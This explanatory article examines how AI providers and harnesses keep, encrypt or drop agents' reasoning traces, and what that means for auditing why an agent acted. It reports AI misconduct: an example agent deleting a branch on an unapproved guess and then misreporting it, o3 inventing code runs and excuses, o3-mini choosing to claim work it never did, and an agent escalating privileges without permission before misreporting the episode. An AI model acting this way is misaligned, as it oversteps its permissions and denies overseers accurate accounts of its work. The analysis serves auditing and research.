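Anthropic says that keeping reasoning across user turns "has no negative effect on model performance", but it gives no figures. The claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that irrelevant content makes the model less focused. Both could be true if Claude is good at ignoring old thinking it doesn't need, but customers have to take that on trust.

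The change in defaults is indirect evidence that keeping old reasoning doesn't clearly make answers worse, since OpenAI and Anthropic have good data on their own models and would be unlikely to choose a default that did. But both companies also want more cache hits. In OpenAI's tests, cache use rose from 40% to 80% after developers moved from Chat Completions to the Responses API. A provider might keep reasoning for that benefit alone, even if it had almost no effect on quality.

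A company can measure the effect on its own agent by comparing two versions that differ only in whether the model can read reasoning from earlier user turns, which the OpenAI and Anthropic settings allow. Both versions would retain reasoning during tool-use loops. Some follow-up tasks should depend on the earlier work, and others should be unrelated to it. The test should also include cases where the earlier reasoning contains a wrong guess, to see whether the model repeats old mistakes. Each version needs enough runs to tell a difference of two or three points from chance.

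The same test could include questions about earlier actions whose answers appear only in the old reasoning. Without its old traces, a model might fix bugs just as well but be much worse at explaining what it did, and none of the benchmarks above would detect that.

### The Claude Code fault

In spring 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed what can happen when a model that normally keeps its reasoning repeatedly loses it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the cause and the fix.

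The fault began as an attempt to save money. Anthropic removes a session's history from the cache after a period of inactivity. When the user returns, the service has to process the whole conversation again, so pruning has no cached prefix to invalidate. In an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team and relayed by InfoQ (2026), a user with 900,000 tokens in context returns after an hour. The service would then have to write all of them to the cache again at once, using up much of the user's allowance.

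On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing old thinking on every turn for the rest of the session.

The problem got worse if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. The message started a new turn, so the service also cleared the thinking from the current task. Claude kept working, but in Anthropic's words it was "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

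Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also said they were reaching their usage limits unusually quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each time it cleared earlier reasoning, it changed the prompt and invalidated the cache. This probably made many sessions more expensive, although the change was intended to reduce their cost.

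The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

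Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic said it would let its review tool read more of the surrounding code and that more of its staff would use the same version as customers.

The complaints don't measure how much the lost reasoning mattered, because Claude Code also ran at a lower default effort level from 4 March to 7 April, which made the model think less. Many users had both problems for most of the time the bug was active. But the forgetfulness and repetition fit lost reasoning well, and they match OpenAI's warning about repeated work in GPT-6.2.

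The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so anyone investigating what Claude Code did in those two weeks who checked only the model's default would wrongly assume that Claude still had its earlier reasoning in context.

The conversation itself might not have revealed the problem. But Anthropic's servers send a clearing report with each response, and a log of those reports should have shown the same removal turn after turn. That would have been a much clearer sign of the problem than the agent's forgetfulness.

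### Is it safer to drop old reasoning?

Another argument for pruning is safety. A user can read the visible conversation and correct mistakes in it, but often can't read the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it shows users only summaries for safety reasons, and providers also hide traces to make their models harder to copy. Many newer Claude models return an empty thinking field by default, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the model to read later. Keeping that copy in context lets the model carry a plan or a mistaken assumption from one turn to the next without the user seeing it.

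In the branch example, the agent could keep using its four-month rule in later jobs even though the user never approved it. If the harness or provider drops the trace after each job, the agent has to work out again what to do. A plan can then last only if it appears somewhere else, such as in a reply, a tool call or a file, where the user is more likely to notice it.

This protection is limited because pruning happens only between user turns. An agent that works for six hours on one instruction can follow a bad plan the whole time. It can also save the plan to a file and read it again the next day.

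The main objection is that pruning also removes evidence. The user couldn't see the guess in line 5 when the agent made it, and now can't learn about it by asking the agent. When an agent can delete files or spend money, that seems a lot to give up to prevent one kind of hidden influence, especially when the agent can carry its plans forward in other ways.

A company can run the agent without old reasoning and still store the traces, encrypted or not, in case it needs to put them back after something goes wrong.

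## Where earlier reasoning is kept, who can read it and what can still remove it?

A company can question an agent about its old reasoning only if a model can still read that reasoning. With most hosted models, the company holds an encrypted trace, and the provider decides which models can read it, from which accounts and in which conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened these conditions in 2026. A company can therefore save everything it receives and still get an answer from a model that can no longer read its earlier reasoning.

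### How an encrypted reasoning block makes the round trip

On a recent Claude model, line 5 of the branch example, the admission that the merge was unconfirmed, would travel like this:

1. Claude writes line 5 as part of its thinking.
2. Anthropic encrypts the full text and returns it in the `signature` field of a thinking block, next to the command that deletes the branches.
3. The harness stores the block and sends it back unchanged with the next request.
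4. Anthropic's servers use the signature to check that Claude generated the block, decrypt it, and put the original words of line 5 into the model's context.

The company's engineers handle the block at step 3, but they see only a long encrypted string. If they write text into the block's empty readable field, Anthropic ignores it and rebuilds the thinking from the encrypted copy, so they can't use that field to give Claude different reasons from the ones it wrote.

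OpenAI uses the `encrypted_content` field of a reasoning item for the same purpose, and Google uses thought signatures.

A model can therefore read reasons that its operator can't see, so the operator can't directly check the model's explanation against them. If Claude says it took a chance on payment-retry because nobody had touched the branch for four months, it may be reporting line 5. But a model without line 5 could give the same answer by guessing from line 4, which shows the missing merge status and the date of the last change.

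### What the customer can read

Customers could once read the whole trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for companies that use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models replaced this with a summary and an encrypted copy. No setting on current Claude models returns the raw trace. Developers can choose how much of a substitute they get with the `display` option:

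| Value of `display` | What the customer can read | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | A summary of the reasoning | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| `omitted` | Nothing; the text field is empty | Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |
| `updates` (beta) | Short progress updates, but no reasoning | None |

A different model writes the summary, and the Claude model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but in an audit a single sentence can matter more than the rest of the trace. A summary of line 5 might read "Checked merge status and decided to delete all three branches", which is true but leaves out the admission. Claude would still have the original in context, so its later explanation could include a detail that the summary lacks. That mismatch alone wouldn't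 show that Claude made the detail up.

Anthropic charges for the full thinking and not for the summary, so an auditor can use the bill to estimate roughly how much a summary leaves out. Suppose Anthropic bills 6,500 output tokens for a response that contains 500 tokens of visible text and tool calls, plus a 300-token summary. The trace was then about 6,000 tokens long, 20 times the length of the summary.

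On the models that return summaries by default, the first few lines of thinking are more detailed than the rest. This helps developers see how Claude understood a prompt, but it probably helps auditors less, since an agent often settles on an action near the end of its reasoning.

Under the newer default, the customer gets no reasoning text. Anthropic says the main benefit is speed, because the visible answer starts sooner. The price is the same. An unattended agent gains little from an answer that starts sooner, and if something goes wrong, a company that never changed the setting will have no readable reasoning from that day. Turning on summaries afterward affects only new responses.

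Claude can also return a `redacted_thinking` block, which holds reasoning that Anthropic has hidden for safety. The block has no readable text under any setting.

OpenAI also offers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and only on request. For its latest models, the customer's organisation may first have to verify its identity. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers in six words. The summary is a first-person paragraph about how to keep the answer brief. A reader could easily mistake a summary written in that style for the trace itself.

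### Models whose operators can read everything

The operator of an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. The forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* reproduces OpenAI's specification for a reasoning item, which has one field for encrypted content and another for clear text from gpt-oss. A company that switches from a hosted OpenAI model to gpt-oss could therefore keep the same kind of record in readable form.

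Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't have to change this. Fireworks AI, for example, returns the reasoning as ordinary text in a field called `reasoning_content`. Developers must send that text back when they build agents on models that think between tool calls. Readable reasoning can still be lost before it reaches the model. According to the automated answer in the vLLM thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*, a since-fixed bug made vLLM drop analysis messages twice.

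An operator who can read line 5 can also search thousands of other traces for phrases like "can't confirm". But the operator can also edit line 5. If it were changed to "The list shows that payment-retry was merged", the model would treat those words as its own earlier reasoning. So an auditor of an open-weight agent can read more, but relies on the operator to have kept an accurate log. The auditor can't learn anything directly from an encrypted block, but the customer can't rewrite it and have the provider accept the result.

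### What compaction keeps

Compaction, the summarising of a long history, can remove reasoning that every other setting would have kept. Anthropic publishes the default prompt for the compaction feature in two of its developer libraries. In it, Anthropic asks Claude for a summary that will let "you (or another instance of yourself)" continue the work, under five headings: the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve. The discoveries should include "Decisions made and their rationale" and which approaches failed and why.

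That gives the agent's reasons a fair chance of surviving, but the summary is meant to help Claude finish the task. By the time of compaction, the agent has already deleted payment-retry. Claude could reasonably write "removed three merged branches" under current state and leave out the guess, because nothing in the remaining work depends on it. Anthropic's sample summary of a file-analysis job lists the number of files, their format and three outdated dependencies, but no decision with a reason attached. The sample is only an illustration, so it is weak evidence of what Claude would write in practice.

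Another problem affects older Claude models such as Haiku 4.5, where a new user message causes Anthropic's servers to drop the earlier thinking. The library sends its request for a summary as a user message, so unless the developer has overridden that default, it apparently asks Claude to explain its decisions when Claude can no longer see its earlier thinking. Claude would then have to infer its reasons from the visible history, and the next instance would read those inferences as a record of the original reasons. Developers can also choose a cheaper model to write the summary, and that model may be unable to read the main model's encrypted reasoning.

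Once the summary is ready, the library discards the old history, including its thinking blocks. Anthropic recommends a simple form of compaction, in which the harness sends only the summary and the next instruction, and says it performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads. That claim is about completing tasks, and a method could do that well while losing most of what an auditor would ask about.

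Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a less destructive option, available since 14 September. Developers can request a signed summary of the older messages and keep the most recent turns word for word after it. The thinking in those recent turns can stay valid. Line 5 would survive if the deletion happened in one of them.

### Moving to another model

Only the model that produced a thinking block, and certain others, can read it. If a conversation moves to a model outside that group, Anthropic drops the blocks and the request goes ahead without them. As a rule, reasoning can move up to a more capable model but not down to a less capable one:

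| The conversation moves from | To | Earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Kept |
| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Dropped |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Kept |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Dropped |
| Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Kept |
| Fable 5.2 | Any model except Mythos 5.2 | Dropped |

The "Kept" entries apply to Anthropic's own service, but some don't apply on every cloud platform. A company may also switch models without deciding to, because some harnesses use a router that picks a model for each request, and some send a request to a second model when the first refuses it.

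This limits who can review an agent's work. Many companies would like to use a cheap model to check an expensive one's conversations, but a reviewer running on Opus 5.5 would see a Fable 5.2 agent's actions without any of its reasoning. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can open those blocks, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, so most companies would have to use Fable 5.2 itself to review the agent's reasoning.

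A stored block may also outlast every model that can read it. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and requests to it now return an error. Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.1, and a future Fable model will probably be able to read blocks from Fable 5.2, but a company that archives encrypted reasoning for years is relying on this compatibility continuing.

Reasoning doesn't carry over between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 model families, even when `reasoning.context` is set to `all_turns`. It is less clear what happens when switching models within a family. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's reasoning, but in the same guide it lists switching to a less capable model in the same family as a reason for removal. Until OpenAI clarifies this, it is safer to assume that such a switch loses the reasoning.

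### Editing earlier messages

In September 2026, Anthropic began checking whether a conversation had changed since Claude wrote each thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, when a block is sent back, the service compares the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the list of tools and the earlier messages with the originals. If anything differs, the service rejects the request with an error. Developers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the model then answers without them.

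Whether the check applies depends on the model and on the age of the customer's account:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes |

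Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 also has the check, but does not include it in the list that distinguishes old accounts from new ones. Customers with older accounts can opt in.

A single edit invalidates all the thinking that comes after it. Suppose the company changes something in the branch conversation before it asks about payment-retry:

| Change | Thinking in line 2 | Thinking in line 5 |
|---|---|---|
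| Add the question at the end | Valid | Valid |
| Black out a name in the branch list (line 4) | Valid | Invalid |
| Reword the system prompt | Invalid | Invalid |
| Take away the tool that deletes branches | Invalid | Invalid |
| Remove line 2 and keep line 5 | Removed | Valid |

A careful investigator might sensibly do several of these things, such as taking away the agent's power to delete anything before questioning it, or telling it in the system prompt that this is an incident review. On a model with the check, either step would cause an error or leave Claude answering without being able to read its earlier reasoning. Anthropic provides ways to do both by adding a message at the end of the conversation instead, which leaves everything before it unchanged.

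If a message refers to an image by its web address and the address later returns a different picture, that counts as an edit and the check fails, even though the harness sent exactly the same text. This could affect an agent that looks at a "latest screenshot" page. Clearing and compaction by Anthropic's own servers don't count as edits, because the check concerns what the customer sent.

To see which blocks Claude didn't receive, developers have to include the beta header `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01` in their request. The response then has a list called `input_transformations`, which gives the position of each dropped block and the reason. The reason is `prefix_binding_mismatch` for an edit and `model_binding_mismatch` for a model that can't read the block. Since 14 September, the list can also contain `thinking_mismatch_allowed`, which marks a block that failed the check but still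 reached the model because the account was exempt.

Without the header there is no list. An edit then normally causes an error, which a developer will notice. But switching models removes the blocks, and nothing in the response shows it. In batch jobs, where a company submits many requests at once, an edit also removes the blocks without an error unless the developer chooses otherwise.

The removal affects only that request, so a company that kept the original conversation should be able to resend it without the edit, and Claude should then be able to read line 5.

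### Does OpenAI's check work the same way?

OpenAI similarly advises developers to return every item the model produced and to preserve the history that led to the reasoning. It enforces this from GPT-6.2 onwards. If the harness rewrites an earlier tool result, for example, OpenAI removes the reasoning that came after it and gives the reason as `prefix_mismatch` in a response field also called `input_transformations`.

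OpenAI's check is more lenient than Anthropic's in some ways. When triggered, it removes the reasoning, whereas Anthropic's rejects the request by default. Developers can also delete a whole earlier item without triggering OpenAI's check, as long as the remaining items stay the same, but deleting an earlier message triggers Anthropic's. Removing reasoning quietly has a drawback for auditors because, unlike an error, it doesn't force a developer to look into the problem.

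OpenAI is stricter about who is asking. Developers can attach a `safety_identifier` to each request to show which user sent it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes earlier reasoning if the current request and the one that produced the reasoning have different identifiers, or if only one of them has an identifier. An investigator who opens a colleague's conversation under their own identifier, or with a script that sends none, could therefore lose the reasoning they came to examine. In the branch example, the company would have to send its question with the identifier of the person who gave the original instruction.

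### Changing accounts

A thinking block from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 works only in the account that created it or a linked account. Accounts under the same parent organisation are linked automatically. If an unlinked account sends the block, Anthropic drops it and lets the request continue without an error. People who switch accounts during a Claude Code session lose the model's earlier thinking in the same way. OpenAI also removes reasoning that came from another organisation.

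These limits probably matter most for outside audits. Suppose the company hires an auditor and gives them a complete copy of the branch conversation, including the encrypted blocks. The auditor loads it into their own account and asks Sonnet 5.5 why it deleted payment-retry. Claude gives a fluent answer without line 5 in its context. It reconstructs that answer from the visible messages, but the auditor could easily report it as the agent's own account of its reasons.

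An auditor would have to use the company's account to question the agent with its reasoning in place. That may be fine for a consultant the company has hired, but it is much more awkward for a regulator, or for an expert working for someone who is suing the company, because the company they are investigating controls their access.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 aren't on Anthropic's list, so another account should still be able to use their blocks, provided the rest of the conversation is unchanged.

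### Why providers restrict reasoning

Both companies say these limits are meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the companies are concerned about people copying someone else's model without permission. Reasoning traces are especially valuable to those people because they show how the model works through a problem.

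Anthropic says that this copying often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting systems can gain dangerous capabilities without the original model's safeguards. It applied the check to new accounts first because most of the abuse it sees comes from them. OpenAI says its own removal rules are one of its safeguards against distillation.

Anthropic gives privacy as a second reason for the account limit. Thinking can contain private information that isn't visible in a transcript, and the limit makes it harder for a shared or leaked transcript to expose that information.

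The explanation is plausible, and it also suits the companies commercially, since a rival that copies a model cheaply can undercut its developer. Anthropic's announcement has no figures on how much copying the checks prevent. The checks more clearly hinder auditors, because an honest outside reviewer wants much the same access as a copier, which is to read a model's full reasoning from an account that didn't create it. Anthropic's alternatives help developers keep their agents running, but they don't give a reviewer the original text.

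### Blocks that the harness never saved

A provider can only restore reasoning that the harness sends back. Older logs from the agent harness Pixir contain no reasoning, according to *0007 reasoning item persistence and replay*, Pixir's design note on adding reasoning to its logs. Nobody can use those older logs to put the missing reasoning back into context.

Pixir also discards a reasoning item whenever the model changes, on the assumption that only the model that produced it can use it. OpenAI's current rule is looser, so Pixir could discard reasoning that a related model could have read. Its developers call dropping an item "always safe" because sending an outdated one might cause an error, but "safe" here means only that the agent keeps running.

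Cursor, a coding tool, has had a similar gap for customers who connect it to a model with their own access key. According to an answer in the forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK*, Cursor may not use an encrypted reasoning block even if it receives one correctly, so continuity between turns can break. Cursor can still show the reasoning on screen as it arrives, so a user would naturally expect the agent to have it available for the next question.

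A harness can also lose thinking blocks by deleting those that look empty. Under Anthropic's newer default, a thinking block has an empty text field, so a developer might well assume it is useless and write code to remove it, which also removes the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to store the whole response and return it unchanged, including blocks with no text. Code that looks only for blocks labelled `thinking` misses those labelled `redacted_thinking`.

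The provider's reports are unlikely to show any of this, because they list the blocks that the provider removed, which can't include blocks it never received.

### When the model refuses to repeat its reasoning

Even when the correct model has the correct blocks in the correct account, it may not repeat what they contain. Anthropic warns that asking Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or the Fable models to include their internal reasoning in a reply might lead to a refusal with the category `reasoning_extraction`. It advises developers to read the thinking blocks instead. These blocks are empty by default on these models, so that advice doesn't help a company that didn't request summaries before the incident.

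The wording of the question probably matters. "Why did you delete payment-retry?" is an ordinary request for an explanation. "Repeat exactly what you wrote before you deleted payment-retry" is much closer to what Anthropic wants to prevent. An auditor might still prefer the second wording because it leaves the agent less room to reinterpret what it wrote.

In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in this category when they arrive before any output, and said it measured few false positives there. This suggests that everyday questions rarely set off the safeguard. It is less reassuring for auditors, because the safeguard protects the agent's exact earlier reasoning, and Anthropic might count refusing an auditor's request for it as correct. Such a refusal reflects a rule against copying and isn't a sign that the agent is hiding what it did.

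## Can a model say why it acted once its reasoning is gone?

An agent that can no longer read its reasoning trace will usually still explain an earlier action if a user asks. The explanation may be right, but the model has to infer it from what remains in the conversation, as an outsider reading the same log would. It often presents this inference as a memory.

### Working out a reason

When the user asks why the agent deleted payment-retry, the model no longer has line 5 of the branch example. It can draw only on the visible record, including the branch list in line 4, and on what it learned in training about how programmers and AI agents behave, including their tendency to treat old branches as finished.

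From this, the model could easily answer, "The merge status was unavailable, but nobody had touched the branch for four months, so I assumed it was merged." That answer matches line 5 almost exactly. But the visible record fits an oversight by the model just as well, so the model could give the same answer even if it were false.

Researchers call a plausible explanation a confabulation when the speaker presents it as a report of the real reasons without having access to them. By that definition, the model's answer is a confabulation even when it happens to match line 5. It would be better for the model to answer that it can't see its earlier reasoning, that the record contains no merge status for payment-retry, and that the agent either missed this or took a chance.

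A reconstruction can be right most of the time. Suppose an agent makes 100 deletions with identical visible records, and it took a chance in 80 of them and overlooked the gap in 20. A model that always answers "I took a chance" is right in 80 cases, and no model that reads only the visible record can be expected to do better. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model remembers why it acted. A model that always gives this answer is also wrong about all 20 oversights, which are the cases where the company needs to fix the tool's warning.

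Real records are rarely identical, and small differences can help show why an agent acted. For example, an agent that noticed the gap might have run a second check on payment-retry, and that command would still be in the conversation.

The visible record can also mislead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' accounts of their work with logs of what they did. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report shifted back toward that plan. Line 8 of the branch example shows this on a small scale, since the agent reported removing merged branches, just as the user had asked. A later model that relies on such a report will tend to explain a tidier version of the work than what the agent did.

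### The Transluce tests of o3

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 invented actions and then defended them. The researchers began with conversations written by people, then had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the user and try to draw out more false claims. They searched the transcripts with automated classifiers and Docent, their tool for analysing large sets of conversations.

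o3 had no way to run code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have done so. In one, it gave the user a large number, said it was prime, and claimed to have tested it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The user asked for the correct number, and o3 said it had closed the program and lost the number. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

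The Transluce researchers suggested several causes, including training that rewards correct final answers however the model reaches them. Another possible cause was that, by the time a user asked o3 how it had got a number, the reasoning trace in which it had produced that number had been discarded. The model no longer had the information to answer, and its training may not have encouraged it to admit this.

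That could well explain the elaborate defences, but nobody tested it by running the same conversations with the traces left in. Discarded reasoning also can't explain a false claim made in the same reply as the work, because the model still has its trace then. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is consistent with the hypothesis but also with a difference in training.

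There is direct evidence for another cause. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to carry out a program exactly as written, which it couldn't do. In its reasoning, the model decided to claim work it hadn't done, which they regard as intentional deception. Keeping the trace in such a case would give the model an accurate record of its decision to mislead the user, though it might not admit to that later.

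No one appears to have published a repeat of the Transluce tests on a newer model. It would now be fairly easy, since a developer can ask GPT-5.6 the same follow-up question with `reasoning.context` set to `current_turn` and then to `all_turns`. If the invented copying mistakes mostly disappear with `all_turns`, discarded reasoning was probably an important cause.

### Can a model keep a secret choice?

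Other researchers have used guessing games to study the same problem. The model replies that it has picked something but doesn't reveal what, so later questions have a right answer that isn't in the visible conversation.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a number between 1 and 10. After the instruction came a fixed reply in which the model said it had thought of one. Then they asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on, each in a separate conversation, and repeated every question 200 times. If a model really has a number in mind, its chances of answering yes must add up to one:

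P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + ... + P(yes to 10) = 1

This holds even if the model picks a different number each time, because exactly one of the ten answers should be yes for any pick. Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, so they denied nearly every number. When models answered yes, they strongly favoured seven.

One version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, came close to the correct total for 1 to 10, but not for most other ranges:

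| Numbers to choose from | GPT-4o's total | Total if it had picked a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.03 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 | 1 |

The model seems to have judged whether each guess sounded likely. An auditor who tested only the range from 1 to 10 would have mistaken this for memory.

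The experiment shows that models will go along with a claim about their own past even when it has no basis. A model is in much the same position when a user asks for a reason it can no longer read. But the experiment doesn't show that dropping a trace causes the failure. The reply "I've thought of an integer" was scripted, so the model apparently never had an opportunity to choose one, even if it was a reasoning model.

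Huang and colleagues also had models pick an object and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, after about 75 questions on average. They attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures probably come from getting comparisons wrong, so this game is weaker evidence about memory than the first.

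### Hangman with and without the trace

The clearest test comes from Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, because they compared the same models with their traces dropped and with their traces kept. The model hosted the game, so it had to choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. The test went like this:

1. A simple program invited the model to play and guessed letters for four turns.
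2. The researchers copied the conversation at that point into several separate branches.
3. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word.
4. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They tried five words that all fitted the visible letters, including the one it had revealed.

To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four. It also failed if it gave the word away during the game. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered a medical student's questions about symptoms. These are the pass rates over 50 runs:

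| Model | Hangman, traces dropped | Hangman, traces kept | Illness, traces dropped | Illness, traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

In Hangman, keeping the traces accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Results were more mixed in the illness task, where Qwen3-32B hardly improved. It often named its illness during the conversation, so its failure had little to do with forgetting.

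Baldelli and colleagues also proved that no model can solve the problem from the visible conversation alone. If two words both fit the letters so far, the model reads the same text whichever one it chose. It must answer the next question with the same probabilities in both cases, although the correct answers differ. A larger model or a random choice doesn't help. The argument also applies to payment-retry if an oversight and a gamble would have left the same visible record.

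Without its traces, the smaller gpt-oss model usually denied every candidate, including the one it had named in another branch, while the larger one often confirmed several different words in Hangman. Auditors could therefore test whether an agent remembers its reasoning by copying the branch conversation and asking "Did you overlook the missing merge status?" in one copy and "Did you see it and take a chance?" in the other. If the agent says yes to both, it isn't remembering. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it is, since a model can make the same guess twice.

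A model needs its choice in context to keep the secret, but it doesn't need the full trace. When Baldelli and colleagues had the software save a short private note after each turn, gpt-oss-120b passed 98% of the Hangman games and Qwen3-235B passed all of them. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the traces.

Baldelli and colleagues documented the same kind of failure in the consumer products ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5).

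The low pass rates don't measure how often models' explanations will be wrong in general, because the researchers picked a task in which the visible conversation couldn't reveal the answer. For most of an agent's actions, the conversation gives better clues. If a user reports a login bug and the model opens `login.py`, it can later give the right reason without its old trace.

### Could a model know its reasons some other way?

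A model might have some information about itself that doesn't come from the text in its context. It might be able to detect its own internal activity, or to predict its own behavior better than another model can.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic tested the first possibility. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters. They told the model that they might add such a pattern to its processing, then asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an added thought and named it correctly before it had written anything that could have given it a hint. Some other models did this less often.

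The test needs control trials, in which the researchers add nothing, because otherwise a model that always reports noticing something would appear able to detect what they add. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), used a prompt stating that half the trials would be controls.

These results are evidence that a model can have some real access to its own state. But the Anthropic researchers warned that Claude may have embellished its answers, for example by calling the thought "overly intense". The same sentence can contain an accurate observation and an invented detail, and a reader has no obvious way to tell which is which.

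This kind of access is also unlikely to recover a pruned reason. In the experiments, the added pattern was active while the model was answering. But when a provider removes line 5, it recomputes the model's internal values for all later text, so the activity that went with the guess is no longer there to detect.

### Do models know their own habits?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on the second possibility. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. A useful explanation should improve the prediction. They measured the improvement as a share of the errors that were left to fix:

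gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Then they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more gain. Some of that advantage may come from reasoning traces that the outside model couldn't read. The Gemma 3 models, which don't produce traces, had the smallest advantage, 1.7 points. That is probably the closest available estimate of how much self-knowledge improves a model's explanations when it has no trace.

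Other work casts doubt on even this advantage. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models to predict their own behaviour and found that they had limited skill at it. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading remark wouldn't change their answer to a maths problem. With the remark added, GPT-5.5 gave a different, wrong answer in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini did so in all ten. Training improved the models' predictions, but Zeng and colleagues didn't find consistent evidence that the improvement came from special access to the models' own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports more favourable results, with models trained to explain their own processing doing so better than other models could, even more capable ones. Models didn't always have this ability before training,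 though, so it's risky to assume that an agent without such training has it.

Even a model that knew its own habits well could give an auditor only part of what they want. It might know that it takes a chance in 80 of 100 such deletions, but not whether this deletion was one of the 80.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

A model can also give a wrong explanation of something it did a moment earlier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total, while another worked out that it ended in 5. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the school method that people usually give when they write out an explanation. Nothing in its context recorded the method it had actually used.

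Mayne and colleagues found a more worrying example in GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between staying on course and hitting four men, or swerving and hitting four women. It stayed on course and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, misled all five models making predictions.

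Pruning didn't cause either error. Restoring a reasoning trace gives the model the reasons it wrote down, which may not include everything that influenced it.

### When something has gone wrong

Auditors usually ask for explanations after an incident, and how they ask can affect the answer. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that read ordinary technical material, then installed software and tried to gain extra privileges without permission. A security restriction stopped part of this. The agent reported the episode to a supervising agent, unprompted, as a technical failure caused by a missing component, but in a structured interview afterward it described a breach of policy.

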